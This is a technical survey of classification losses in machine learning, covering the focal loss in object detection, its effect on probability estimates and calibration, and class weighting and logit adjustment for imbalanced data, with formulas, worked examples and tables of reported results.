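On COCO, Chen and colleagues count about 1,000 background anchors for every anchor on an object, and each anchor has 80 yes-or-no predictions, so N_b is about 80,000 times N_f. Per "yes" prediction, the expression is about 40,000 at p = 0.5 and 800 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.00001, which is close to the true share of "yes" predictions, the two terms almost cancel and the size is only 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for the focal loss with its usual settings and p = 0.01. The focal loss therefore reduces the initial gradient to a manageable size, as does a better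 starting bias.

RetinaNet trained with cross-entropy scored almost as well as with the focal loss when the two losses started at a similar size. At π = 0.01, cross-entropy starts at about 809 per object anchor and the focal loss at 1.19. Setting π to 0.00001 and multiplying the classification loss by 0.1 lowers the starting cross-entropy to 1.23. Chen and colleagues trained RetinaNet with these settings and obtained 36.3 AP, against 36.4 with the focal loss.

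The multiplier has to keep the gradient at the right scale throughout training. Once the network has learned that almost everything is background, the gradient shrinks, and a small multiplier makes it too small. AP fell to 26.8 with a multiplier of 0.01 and to 1.6 with 0.001. With a multiplier of 1, training diverged at every starting bias tried, including π = 0.00001. The calculation for an untrained network does not predict divergence at π = 0.00001, because the average gradient is small at that bias. Objects and background differ in how they respond to the parameters, so gradients that cancel on average can still be large in particular directions.

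To avoid tuning by hand, Chen and colleagues set π to the actual share of "yes" predictions and rescaled the classification loss in every batch to match the box loss, times a learned factor δ. Their total loss is

L_box + δ r L_CE − ln δ, with r = L_box / L_CE,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and training treats r as a constant when it computes gradients. This looks like a rule without an objective, but a little algebra supplies one for a fixed batch. The best δ is 1/L_box, and at that value the model's parameters follow the gradient of L_box + ln L_CE. Every anchor counts equally within L_CE. The logarithm keeps the classification gradient from fading as L_CE falls.

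| Detector | Usual method | AP, usual method | AP, equal weights with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Focal loss | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| FCOS, which classifies points instead of anchors | Focal loss | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector | Random sampling at fixed ratios | 36.8 | 38.4 |

Adding the same rescaling to the focal loss gave 36.5 for RetinaNet and 37.1 for FCOS, so rescaling does not improve every classification loss. The advantage over the focal loss was also 0.6 points with a larger RetinaNet and 0.8 on VOC07. One gain this small would be weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains.

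Lin and colleagues were right that imbalance causes the trouble and that untreated cross-entropy fails, but the later results undermine the idea that a detector must give hard anchors extra weight to learn well. Cross-entropy already gives these anchors larger gradients. Its gradient with respect to the model's score is proportional to 1 − p_t, so it is 90 times as large at p_t = 0.1 as at p_t = 0.99.

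Chen and colleagues also argue that, because new images contain the same excess of background anchors as the training images, reweighting fits the detector to a mixture it will not encounter in use. This is right if the target is cross-entropy, since the unweighted average estimates the expected loss on new images and a focal-weighted average does not. But people judge detectors by AP, and average cross-entropy is only a proxy for AP.

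### Weighting down the hardest anchors too

*Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2018) introduces a gradient harmonising mechanism that gives less weight to both very easy and very hard examples. It measures difficulty by 1 − p_t, the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the model's score. In a trained detector, most anchors had values near 0, and slightly more had values near 1 than in the middle. Li and colleagues regard the anchors near 1 as outliers, because the trained model still gets them wrong and fitting them better may make it worse on the others.

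Their method divides the range from 0 to 1 into M equal bins and counts the anchors in each. An anchor in a bin with R of the N anchors gets the weight

β = N / (R M).

Each occupied bin has the same total weight, N/M, so anchors in more crowded bins get smaller weights. If the bins are equally full, every weight is 1. With four bins, examples A and B each have a bin to themselves and get weight 1, while C and D share the top bin and get 0.5. This method therefore halves the gradients of C and D, which the focal loss raises.

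With 30 bins, the method reached 35.8 AP, compared with 35.6 for a focal loss that Li and colleagues retrained at the same image size. The difference is too small to show that either treatment of hard anchors is better, and the experiment does not separate the method's effect on outliers from its effect on easy anchors. The method avoids the special starting bias, but each training step took 0.82 seconds, compared with 0.57 for cross-entropy.

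The same comparison lists cross-entropy at only 28.6 AP. Li and colleagues used π = 0.01 for that baseline and found the classification loss very small. They multiplied it by 20, but it was still very small at the end of training. Chen and colleagues' 36.3 AP suggests that much of the apparent gain over cross-entropy came from the baseline's badly scaled loss.

Harmonising also lacks a clear objective. An anchor's weight depends on how many others fall in its bin, and in practice on a running average of counts from earlier batches. The weighted loss can jump when an anchor crosses from one bin to the next. No measure of performance implies that all levels of difficulty should have equal total weight, and Li and colleagues concede that the best distribution of gradients is hard to define.

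### Anchors that matter for average precision

If the goal is a high AP, easy anchors may deserve more weight. *Prime Sample Attention in Object Detection* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) bases its argument on how AP is measured. Before AP is computed, non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster of overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. A detector therefore needs to score one well-placed box per object above its neighbours, and high scores on the other boxes don't improve AP and can lower it.

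Suppose two overlapping boxes cover the same object, with IoUs of 0.92 and 0.57, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first box, which counts as correct at nine of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. Further training raises the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.90. The total cross-entropy on the two boxes drops from 0.80 to 0.33, but the detector gets worse, because non-maximum suppression now keeps the second box, which is correct at only two thresholds.

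Cao and colleagues illustrated the point with a simulation on a trained detector. They raised the scores of object boxes by enough to cut the total loss by a fixed amount, such as 10%. Raising only the scores of the highest-ranked boxes gave better precision and recall than spreading the change over more boxes.

They rank object boxes by first sorting the boxes around each object by IoU. The best box of every object comes ahead of all the second-best boxes, and so on, and boxes of equal rank are ordered by IoU. They rank background boxes the same way, but with clusters in place of objects and the model's highest object score in place of IoU. The weight then falls with rank. An object box halfway down the ranking gets a quarter of the top weight, and a background box halfway down gets 0.71 of it. A final rescaling keeps the total loss on each group unchanged. This matters given Chen and colleagues'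 results, because it separates the choice of examples from the size of the loss.

The full method also lets the box loss influence the classification scores, so badly placed boxes receive lower scores. Cao and colleagues compared the method with random sampling and hard-example mining, using Faster R-CNN on COCO.

| Object boxes | Background boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 36.4 |
| Hard | Random | 36.0 |
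| Random | Hard | 36.9 |
| Hard | Hard | 36.8 |
| Prime | Prime | 38.5 |

Mining hard object boxes lowered AP. These boxes tended to have high losses and poor overlap with the object, while the prime ones had low losses and good overlap. Reweighting alone reached an AP of 37.9, 1.5 points above random sampling, and the full method gained 2.1 points. The full method gained only 0.4 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 3.2 at 0.75, as one would expect if it mainly helps the best-placed box get the highest score.

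These weights follow from a stated measure of performance, unlike those of the focal loss or gradient harmonising. However, the method computes them from ranks within training batches, so it does not minimise an estimate of AP on new images. The weights are related to AP through the way the ranking is designed.

### Classification losses in recent detectors

The focal loss remains in use, particularly in detection transformers (DETRs). These models output a fixed set of predictions, pair each object with one of them and treat the rest as background. *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (2023) notes that most variants inherited their losses from Deformable DETR, an early model, and that the detector DINO uses the focal loss for classification. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) still follows Deformable DETR and applies the focal loss to both paired and background predictions.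 *FogTTA* (2026), which adapts detectors to fog, trains its initial model with the version that includes α. *Real-Time Beach Litter Detection and Counting* (2025) uses α = 0.25 and γ = 2 in the cost for pairing predictions with objects.

Other detectors use descendants of the focal loss that take box quality into account. *SFFR* (2025), a detector for aerial images, replaces binary cross-entropy with the varifocal loss. If p is the predicted score and q is the IoU between the predicted box and the object, the loss is

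−q [q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] for objects, and −α p^γ ln(1 − p) for background.

The background term keeps the focusing factor. For objects, q is both the desired score and the weight, so a well-placed box counts for more, much as in prime sample attention. The drawback is that a prediction with an IoU of 0.2 gets only a fifth of the full weight. *DEIM* (2024) argues that this weighting suits detectors with dense anchors but gives too little emphasis to the poorly placed matches common in DETRs. Its matchability-aware loss emphasizes these matches more. The supplement to the conference version, *DEIM* (2025), lists γ = 1.5 for all four model sizes.

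Despite its similar name, the "distribution focal loss" concerns the position of a box rather than its class. It trains the model to predict the distance to each side of the box as a probability distribution, typically over 16 values, which limits how large a box can be. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, removed this loss from their widely used family of detectors. In a matched comparison, the change raised AP by 0.3 points on images 640 pixels wide and by 1.3 points at 1,280 pixels.

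## What a network trained with the focal loss estimates

Average precision depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so the detection results do not show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right. Some uses need scores with that meaning. For example, a doctor might check every scan on which a classifier's confidence is below 0.8. This rule makes sense only if the confidence is close to the true chance that the classifier is right.

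### The best output for two classes

Take an input that belongs to class 1 with true probability η and to class 2 with probability 1 − η. If the model gives class 1 the probability q, the expected focal loss, without α_t, is

−η (1 − q)^γ ln q − (1 − η) q^γ ln(1 − q).

At the minimum the derivative is zero. The derivative of each term is the cross-entropy derivative times the gradient factor g derived for object detection, so

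η g(q) / q = (1 − η) g(1 − q) / (1 − q), with g(q) = (1 − q)^γ − γ q (1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q.

Cross-entropy has γ = 0 and g = 1 everywhere, which gives q = η. For other values of γ, rearranging gives the true odds as the model's odds times a correction:

η / (1 − η) = [q / (1 − q)] × [g(1 − q) / g(q)].

Suppose γ = 2 and the model's output is 0.70. Then g(0.70) is 0.240 and g(0.30) is 0.996, so the correction factor g(0.30)/g(0.70) is 4.15. Multiplying the model's odds of 2.33 by this factor gives odds of 9.69, which correspond to a true probability of 0.906.

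| Model's output | True probability, γ = 0 | True probability, γ = 1 | True probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

With γ = 2, the doctor in the example would have to check every scan on which the classifier's true chance of being right was below about 98%.

### Right class, wrong probability

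Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved two theorems for the general case in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*. A loss is classification-calibrated if its exact minimiser picks the most probable class for every input. It is strictly proper if only the true class probabilities minimise it. The focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ but strictly proper only when γ = 0.

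Both results follow from the condition for a minimum. With several classes, the outputs q_i must add up to 1, so at the minimum no small transfer of probability from one class to another can lower the expected loss. This means that η_i g(q_i) / q_i has the same value, λ, for every class. Solving for η_i, and using the fact that the true probabilities also add up to 1, gives the recovery formula:

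η_i = h(q_i) / Σ_j h(q_j), with h(q) = q / g(q).

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that h is strictly increasing, so the class with the highest output is also the most probable one, and applying the formula never changes the predicted class. The outputs equal the true probabilities only in special cases, such as when all classes are equally likely or one class is certain.

These theorems cover the loss without α_t. With RetinaNet's usual settings, α = 0.25 multiplies the true odds corresponding to a given output by 3, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.75. The order of the scores stays the same, and average precision depends only on that order.

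The highest output understates the true probability whenever it lies between 0.5 and 1. With two classes, it always lies in that range unless the outputs are tied or one of them is 1. With many classes and a small γ, the highest output can instead overstate the true probability when it is low. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found numerical examples of this with as few as five classes, but only for γ up to 0.03.

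Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, trained a small network with the focal loss at γ = 1 to tell whether a handwritten digit was a 1, using two coarse measurements of each image. The measurements had only 16 possible combinations, so the probability of a 1 could be estimated for each combination by counting. The network's outputs were within 0.017 of the theoretical minimiser.

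The true probabilities can still be recovered from the distorted outputs. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) defines a proper composite loss as a proper loss combined with a link function, which connects probabilities to the model's outputs. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) shows that several improper losses are strictly proper composite with the right link, and gives a sufficient condition called calmness. Shah and colleagues cite this result as covering the focal loss, for which the recovery formula acts as the inverse link. The hinge loss of the support vector machine has no such formula, because its minimiser does not determine the true probabilities.

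### Why very small probabilities can fall further

The recovery formula converts outputs to true probabilities. Shah and colleagues studied the opposite direction and showed that the minimiser raises some probabilities and lowers others, depending on their size. Since h is increasing, the output for a class is higher than its true probability exactly when g(η_i) is greater than λ. The factor g is 1 at a probability of zero, rises to a peak and then falls to 0 at a probability of one. The minimiser therefore raises middling probabilities and lowers high ones. If λ is above 1, it also lowers very small ones, which Shah and colleagues call over-suppression.

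When one class dominates, λ is small and the network's outputs for rare classes are higher than their true probabilities. With γ = 2, true probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become outputs of about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. If instead ten classes each have a probability of 0.0999 and an eleventh has 0.001, λ is about 1.22 and the output for the eleventh class is 0.0008, which is below its true probability.

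Over-suppression never occurs with two classes, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that it never occurs with three. In their four-class example, with γ = 0.2, the smallest probability falls only from 1.96% to 1.95%. They also prove that λ cannot exceed the peak of g. For γ = 2, g peaks at 1.22 near a probability of 0.1, so over-suppression affects only probabilities below about 0.1 and lowers them by at most 18%. A large enough γ removes over-suppression but also pushes the outputs for all classes towards equality.

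A class that is rare in the dataset can still be probable for a given image. For example, a clear photograph of a rare bird may leave little doubt about the species. Over-suppression affects ambiguous inputs for which many other classes are plausible, and it cannot affect RetinaNet's yes-or-no predictions.

Because the focal loss preserves the order of the class probabilities, its exact minimiser predicts a rare class only when that class is the most probable one, even where the loss raises the class's output. The minimiser of cross-entropy does the same. If a network trained with the focal loss recognises more members of rare classes, it must be far from the exact minimiser, for example because it is too small or training stopped early. Minimising a target such as balanced error requires different decisions, which the focusing factor does not produce.

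### Better calibration from a loss that distorts probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group test predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Although cross-entropy is strictly proper, large networks trained with it are often overconfident on new data.

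The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern expected loss over the whole distribution, whereas a typical training set contains each image once, with one label. A network that can fit every label minimises the average training loss, whether cross-entropy or focal loss, by giving each label a probability of 1.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, argued that the focal loss counteracts overconfidence by rewarding uncertainty. If y is the distribution of the label and q the model's output, they show that

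focal loss ≥ KL(y‖q) − γ H(q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the output is from the label distribution. The entropy H is high when the output spreads probability over many classes. For γ ≥ 1, the bound follows from the inequality (1 − q)^γ ≥ 1 − γq.

The bound is a weak explanation because its two sides can be minimized at very different probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, the label is certain and γ = 2. The right-hand side is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.68, but the focal loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. At a probability of 0.5 the right-hand side is −0.69, so the bound is uninformative there because the focal loss is never negative.

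Mukhoti and colleagues' second argument, based on the gradient, is more convincing. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, training can still reduce cross-entropy by enlarging the weights. This makes every prediction more confident, including wrong ones on new images. The focal loss slows the growth of the weights by shrinking the gradient on examples the network already classifies confidently. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they saw the test loss on misclassified images rise sharply after epoch 150 under cross-entropy, and much less under the focal loss. The last layer's weights also ended up smaller with the focal loss.

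They compared ECE before and after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the scores entering the network's final softmax layer by a constant T. A T above 1 lowers confidence. They chose T to minimise ECE on validation data. The table gives their results, in percent, for cross-entropy and for the focal loss with γ = 3.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal loss, scaled |
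|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 4.35 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 17.52 | 5.13 | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 15.32 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.87 |
| 20 Newsgroups (documents) | 17.92 | 8.67 | 2.39 | 3.51 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 7.37 | 16.05 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

Before temperature scaling, the networks trained with the focal loss were much better calibrated on four of the five datasets. On the Sentiment Treebank, calibration was much worse, and the best temperature T was 0.5, so the network was underconfident. Temperature scaling is simple and leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so the scaled columns are the fairer comparison. After scaling, the focal loss gave better calibration on three datasets and worse on two. It raised the test error from 26.7% to 29.3% on 20 Newsgroups and changed it by less than 0.7 percentage points on the others.

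### Two errors that can cancel

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain the improvement more directly. They prove that the focal loss is equivalent to raising the model's confidence with a fixed map, which is the recovery formula, and then applying a proper loss to the result. Training with the focal loss is therefore the same as adding a sharpening layer to the end of the network, training with a proper loss, and removing the layer before use.

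Suppose that 80 of 100 training examples with the same features are positive. With γ = 2, the output that minimizes the loss is a little under 0.63, and the sharpening map turns it into 0.80. On new data, overfitting tends to make the sharpened probability too high. If the sharpened probability is 0.98 for inputs on which the model is right 80% of the time, the output before sharpening is about 0.80, which matches the model's accuracy because the focal loss lowers the output by about as much as overfitting raises it.

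For two classes, the map is almost the same as temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. Leaving the map out is therefore like dividing the scores by about 1.8 when γ = 1 and by about 2.75 when γ = 2. Komisarenko and Kull note that networks trained with cross-entropy often need a T between 1.5 and 3, so common values of γ happen to provide a correction of about the right size.

Under this account, the best γ should increase with overfitting, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues had already found. On CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the data, the best value was 3. Applying the recovery formula improved calibration on SVHN, a larger set of house-number photographs, but worsened it on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. There, the formula removed the underconfidence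 that was offsetting the effect of overfitting. In further experiments, the focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets.

Good calibration with the focal loss thus depends on matching γ to a network's overconfidence on new data, which the training loss does not measure. Komisarenko and Kull suggest applying both the focal map and temperature scaling after training, with parameters fitted on validation data. On three image datasets, this gave better calibration than temperature scaling alone.

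### Opposite weights with the same aim

Earlier work reported that calibration also improves with an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p_t)^γ ln p_t, which gives more weight to easy examples. This is hard to explain if the focal loss improves calibration by emphasizing the right examples, because the opposite weighting should then make it worse. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses with a new weighting based on selective classification, in which a model makes no prediction when its confidence is low.

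Their weight depends on the confidence s in the predicted class, whether or not that class matches the label. Let G(s) be the share of examples with confidence of at most s, and let τ be a threshold. The weight is

−ln(1 − G(s)) / G(τ) for s below τ, and −ln(1 − G(τ)) / G(τ) otherwise.

The least confident predictions get weights near zero, and all predictions above the threshold get the same weight. The threshold keeps the weights from growing without limit for the most confident predictions, whose exact ranking Zhou and colleagues consider mostly noise.

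The four examples used throughout show how the rules differ. The table uses γ = 2 for both focal losses and sets τ so that G(τ) = 0.75.

| Example | p_t | Confidence | Focal weight | Inverse focal weight | Selective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 3.80 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.85 |
| D (wrong label) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.85 |

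The focal and inverse focal losses rank the examples in opposite orders. Like the focal loss, the selective rule gives more weight to C and D than to B, because the model's confident predictions contradict the labels of C and D. But it also gives full weight to A, which gets almost no weight under the focal loss.

Zhou and colleagues trained ten combinations of network and image dataset, with three random seeds each. Their focal loss used a schedule from Mukhoti and colleagues, with γ = 5 for p_t below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. These are four of the results, as ECE in percent before temperature scaling.

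| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal | Inverse focal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.00 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 7.18 | 4.51 | 10.70 | 2.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-Small | 4.65 | 4.14 | 6.28 | 1.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin-Tiny | 1.62 | 7.69 | 3.00 | 1.42 |

Across all ten comparisons with cross-entropy, the selective loss had a lower ECE every time, the focal loss four times and the inverse focal loss never. The selective loss was less accurate than cross-entropy in seven of them, by up to 2.1 points. Zhou and colleagues tuned the selective loss's threshold, smoothing and confidence measure for each network but used one fixed schedule for the focal loss, so part of the selective loss's advantage may come from tuning.

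The focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 in this study, but much better in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues. The difference fits the idea that the error from the focal loss cancels the network's overconfidence. This study kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, its best temperature was only 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the earlier study, so there was little overconfidence to cancel.

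Zhou and colleagues found that the best temperature T was 0.7 to 0.9 for the focal loss, so its outputs needed sharpening, and 1.1 to 1.4 for the inverse focal loss, so its outputs needed softening. These values indicate that the focal loss was underconfident and the inverse focal loss overconfident, which is the opposite of how the paper describes them.

They also found that the released code for a published variant, the dual focal loss, does not match its formula. The formula weights an example by (1 − p_t + p_j)^γ, where p_j is the highest probability given to any other class, but the code leaves out p_j when the model misclassifies the example. With p_t = 0.3, p_j = 0.6 and γ = 2, the weight should be 1.69, but the code uses 0.49. This code gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in nine of the ten comparisons, but because of the mismatch, those results are no evidence for the stated principle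 of giving misclassified examples more weight.

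## Weights by class frequency and the balanced error

A network trained with the focal loss still does best by predicting the most probable class, which puts rare classes at a disadvantage on ambiguous inputs. Suppose a wildlife survey has 5,000 photographs of deer and 50 of lynx. A model that always predicts "deer" has an error rate of about 1% but never finds a lynx. Weights by class frequency address this problem, and one version follows directly from the error we choose to minimize.

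### The best rule for balanced error

With K classes, the balanced error is

(1/K) Σ_y P(prediction ≠ y | true class is y).

The model that always answers "deer" is wrong on no deer and on every lynx, so its balanced error is 50%.

To find the best rule, write π_y for the share of class y in the training distribution and p(x|y) for the density of inputs within that class. If a rule assigns class c(x) to input x, its balanced accuracy is (1/K) ∫ p(x|c(x)) dx, because each input adds only to the accuracy of the class that the rule assigns to it. The integral is largest when c(x) is the class with the highest p(x|y) at every x. By Bayes' theorem p(x|y) equals p(y|x) p(x)/π_y, and p(x) is the same for every class, so the best prediction is the class with the largest

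p(y|x) / π_y.

In the survey, this rule predicts "lynx" whenever the probability of a lynx exceeds 1%, its share of the training set. Many of those predictions will be wrong, but this is acceptable under balanced error because one missed lynx adds as much to that error as 100 mislabelled deer.

Inverse-frequency weights lead to the same rule. If the classes are equally common in the test population and the photographs within each class have the same distribution as in training, the importance ratio is (1/K) p(x|y) / [π_y p(x|y)] = 1/(K π_y), which is 0.505 for a deer and 50.5 for a lynx. As with the day and night photographs, the weighted loss estimates the loss on this test population, and the exact minimiser of weighted cross-entropy gives each class a probability proportional to p(y|x)/π_y.

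The derivation assumes that p(x|y) is the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, whose few training examples may not represent new ones well. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate is noisy because 50 photographs carry half of the total weight. The effect of class weights can also fade during long training.

### The effective number of examples

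Cui, Jia and colleagues wanted weights that were less extreme. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that further examples of a class add less and less, because many are near-duplicates. Suppose a class contains N distinct prototypes, and that each new example either repeats one already seen or shows a new one. If the first n − 1 examples cover E_{n−1} prototypes on average, the next is a repeat with probability E_{n−1}/N. The expected number covered is then

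E_n = 1 + β E_{n−1}, with β = (N − 1)/N,

and, since E_1 = 1, the solution is E_n = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β). Each example gets a weight proportional to 1/E_n, where n is the size of its class. In practice Cui and colleagues use one β for all classes and tune it.

With β = 0.999, the effective number is 993 for the 5,000 deer and 48.8 for the 50 lynx. Each lynx example therefore gets about 20 times the weight of a deer example, compared with 100 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

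The overlap argument concerns how much information the examples carry, not how common lynx will be where people use the model, so we have to work out the target from the weights. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) proves that weighting classes is equivalent to training on a population in which each class's share is proportional to its old share times its weight.

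| β | Weight of a lynx relative to a deer | Share of lynx in the equivalent population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.999 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 79 | 44% |
| Approaching 1 (inverse frequency) | 100 | 50% |

The intermediate ratio thus minimises an estimate of the loss in a population with 17% lynx, which is not the intended target. It is better justified on statistical grounds because, like raising the importance ratio to a power below 1, it introduces some bias towards common classes but makes the estimate less noisy.

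Cui and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. They made long-tailed versions of the CIFAR image sets by deleting training images until the largest class was up to 200 times the size of the smallest. The test sets stayed balanced, so the ordinary test error equals the balanced error. At a ratio of 100, their best class-balanced loss lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 29.6% to 25.4%, with β = 0.9999. On CIFAR-100, where the rarest class had five images, the same β with ordinary cross-entropy raised the error from 61.7% to 66.0%, although these weights are almost exactly the importance ratios for the test set. The best setting on CIFAR-100 used β = 0.9, which gives the rarest class only 2.4 times the weight of the most common class, and gave an error of 60.4%.

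Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller β to CIFAR-100's narrower classes, which they say contain fewer prototypes. But β = 0.9 would mean ten prototypes per class, which seems too few for photographs. It seems more likely that the smaller β helps because large weights on five images make the network overfit them. The 60.4% is also the lowest error among 20 combinations of loss and β, so some of the small gain may be luck.

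### Larger margins for rare classes

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, start from a bound on balanced error. The margin of an example is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. Let γ_j be the smallest margin among the n_j training examples of class j. If the model classifies every training example correctly, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and smaller terms,

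balanced error ≤ (1/K) Σ_j (1/γ_j) √(C/n_j),

where C measures the complexity of the model. Rare classes have a small n_j, so they need larger margins to keep their terms down.

With two classes, shifting the decision boundary increases one margin and reduces the other by the same amount. Minimising 1/(γ_1 √n_1) + 1/(γ_2 √n_2) with γ_1 + γ_2 fixed gives margins proportional to n_j^(−1/4). The lynx margin should therefore be 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times the deer margin. Cao and colleagues' loss applies this rule to any number of classes by subtracting Δ_y = c/n_y^(1/4), where c is a tuned constant, from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy.

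The bound is on balanced error, which is the right target, but it only loosely justifies the loss. The derivation covers only two classes, and Cao and colleagues note that a tighter type of bound would give an exponent of −1/3. Menon and colleagues also show that the loss is not consistent for balanced error, so minimising it exactly may not give the lowest balanced error, even with two classes and unlimited data. They acknowledge that the two results apply to different situations, since the bound assumes that the model separates the training classes perfectly, whereas the inconsistency matters when classes overlap.

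### Logit adjustment

The method of Menon and colleagues applies the optimal rule to the model's scores, or logits. In a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the score f_y of class y estimates ln p(y|x), up to a constant shared by all classes. Dividing p(y|x) by π_y corresponds to subtracting ln π_y from f_y, so the adjusted prediction is the class with the largest f_y − ln π_y.

Suppose a photograph has a score of 4.0 for deer and 1.0 for lynx, which makes the probability of a lynx 4.7%. Subtracting the logarithms of the class shares, −0.01 and −4.62, gives adjusted scores of 4.01 and 5.62, so the prediction changes to "lynx". In a population with equal numbers of both animals, the probability of a lynx would be 83%.

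The adjustment can also go into the training loss:

−ln [ exp(f_y + ln π_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k + ln π_k) ].

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so at the minimum f_y + ln π_y equals ln p(y|x) plus a constant. The raw score f_y therefore equals ln[p(y|x)/π_y] plus a constant, and predicting the class with the largest raw score minimizes the balanced error. This makes the loss consistent for the balanced error, even though every training example has the same weight.

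Menon and colleagues prove that the training loss is consistent for any positive numbers δ_y if it gives each class y the weight δ_y/π_y and adds ln δ_y to that class's score. Setting δ_y = 1 gives inverse-frequency weights, and δ_y = π_y gives logit adjustment. In the lynx example, the loss with effective-number weights would become consistent if training also added 1.6 to the deer score.

Applying both class-balanced sampling and logit adjustment in full corrects for the imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 of 45.8% with class-balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. All three runs used the same data augmentation method. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to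 48.7%.

### When the temperature is not 1

Many implementations multiply ln π_y by a tunable temperature τ. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that the logit-adjusted loss is inconsistent for balanced error whenever τ differs from 1, because the minimiser then picks the class with the largest p(y|x)/π_y^τ. This is the best rule for a population with class shares proportional to π_y^(1−τ). With τ = 0.5, deer would be ten times as common as lynx in that population.

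Tuning τ can still help. Menon and colleagues adjusted the scores of a trained network on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and got a balanced error of 22.6% with τ = 1 and 19.1% with the best τ. The 19.1% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best possible value of τ. The theorem concerns exact minimisers, and real networks are often overconfident. A τ above 1 also corrects overconfidence, because subtracting τ ln π_y gives the same ranking as temperature scaling with T = τ and then subtracting ln π_y.

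Cortes and colleagues propose a family of losses, each with its own offset. They replace −ln p_t with (1 − p_t^r)/r, where r is between 0 and 1; this approaches −ln p_t as r goes to 0. The outputs that minimise this loss are proportional to p(y|x)^(1/(1−r)), so the offset must be (ln π_y)/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the outputs are proportional to the squared probabilities and the offset doubles. The resulting generalised logit-adjusted loss is consistent for 0 ≤ r < 1.

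A second family, the class-aware losses, uses inverse-frequency weights and divides the scores by a margin parameter for each class. Its guarantee also covers models with bounded scores, for which logit adjustment can fail even at τ = 1. The guarantee worsens with 1/√π_min rather than 1/π_min, where π_min is the share of the rarest class. The main proof sets all the margin parameters to 1, but the experiments used values near the cube root of class size.

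The table gives balanced error in percent at an imbalance ratio of 100. Cortes and colleagues report the error summed over classes, so their figures are divided here by the number of classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2 | 61.5 | 53.5 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 28.0 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.2 | 51.4 |
| Class-aware | 21.9 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
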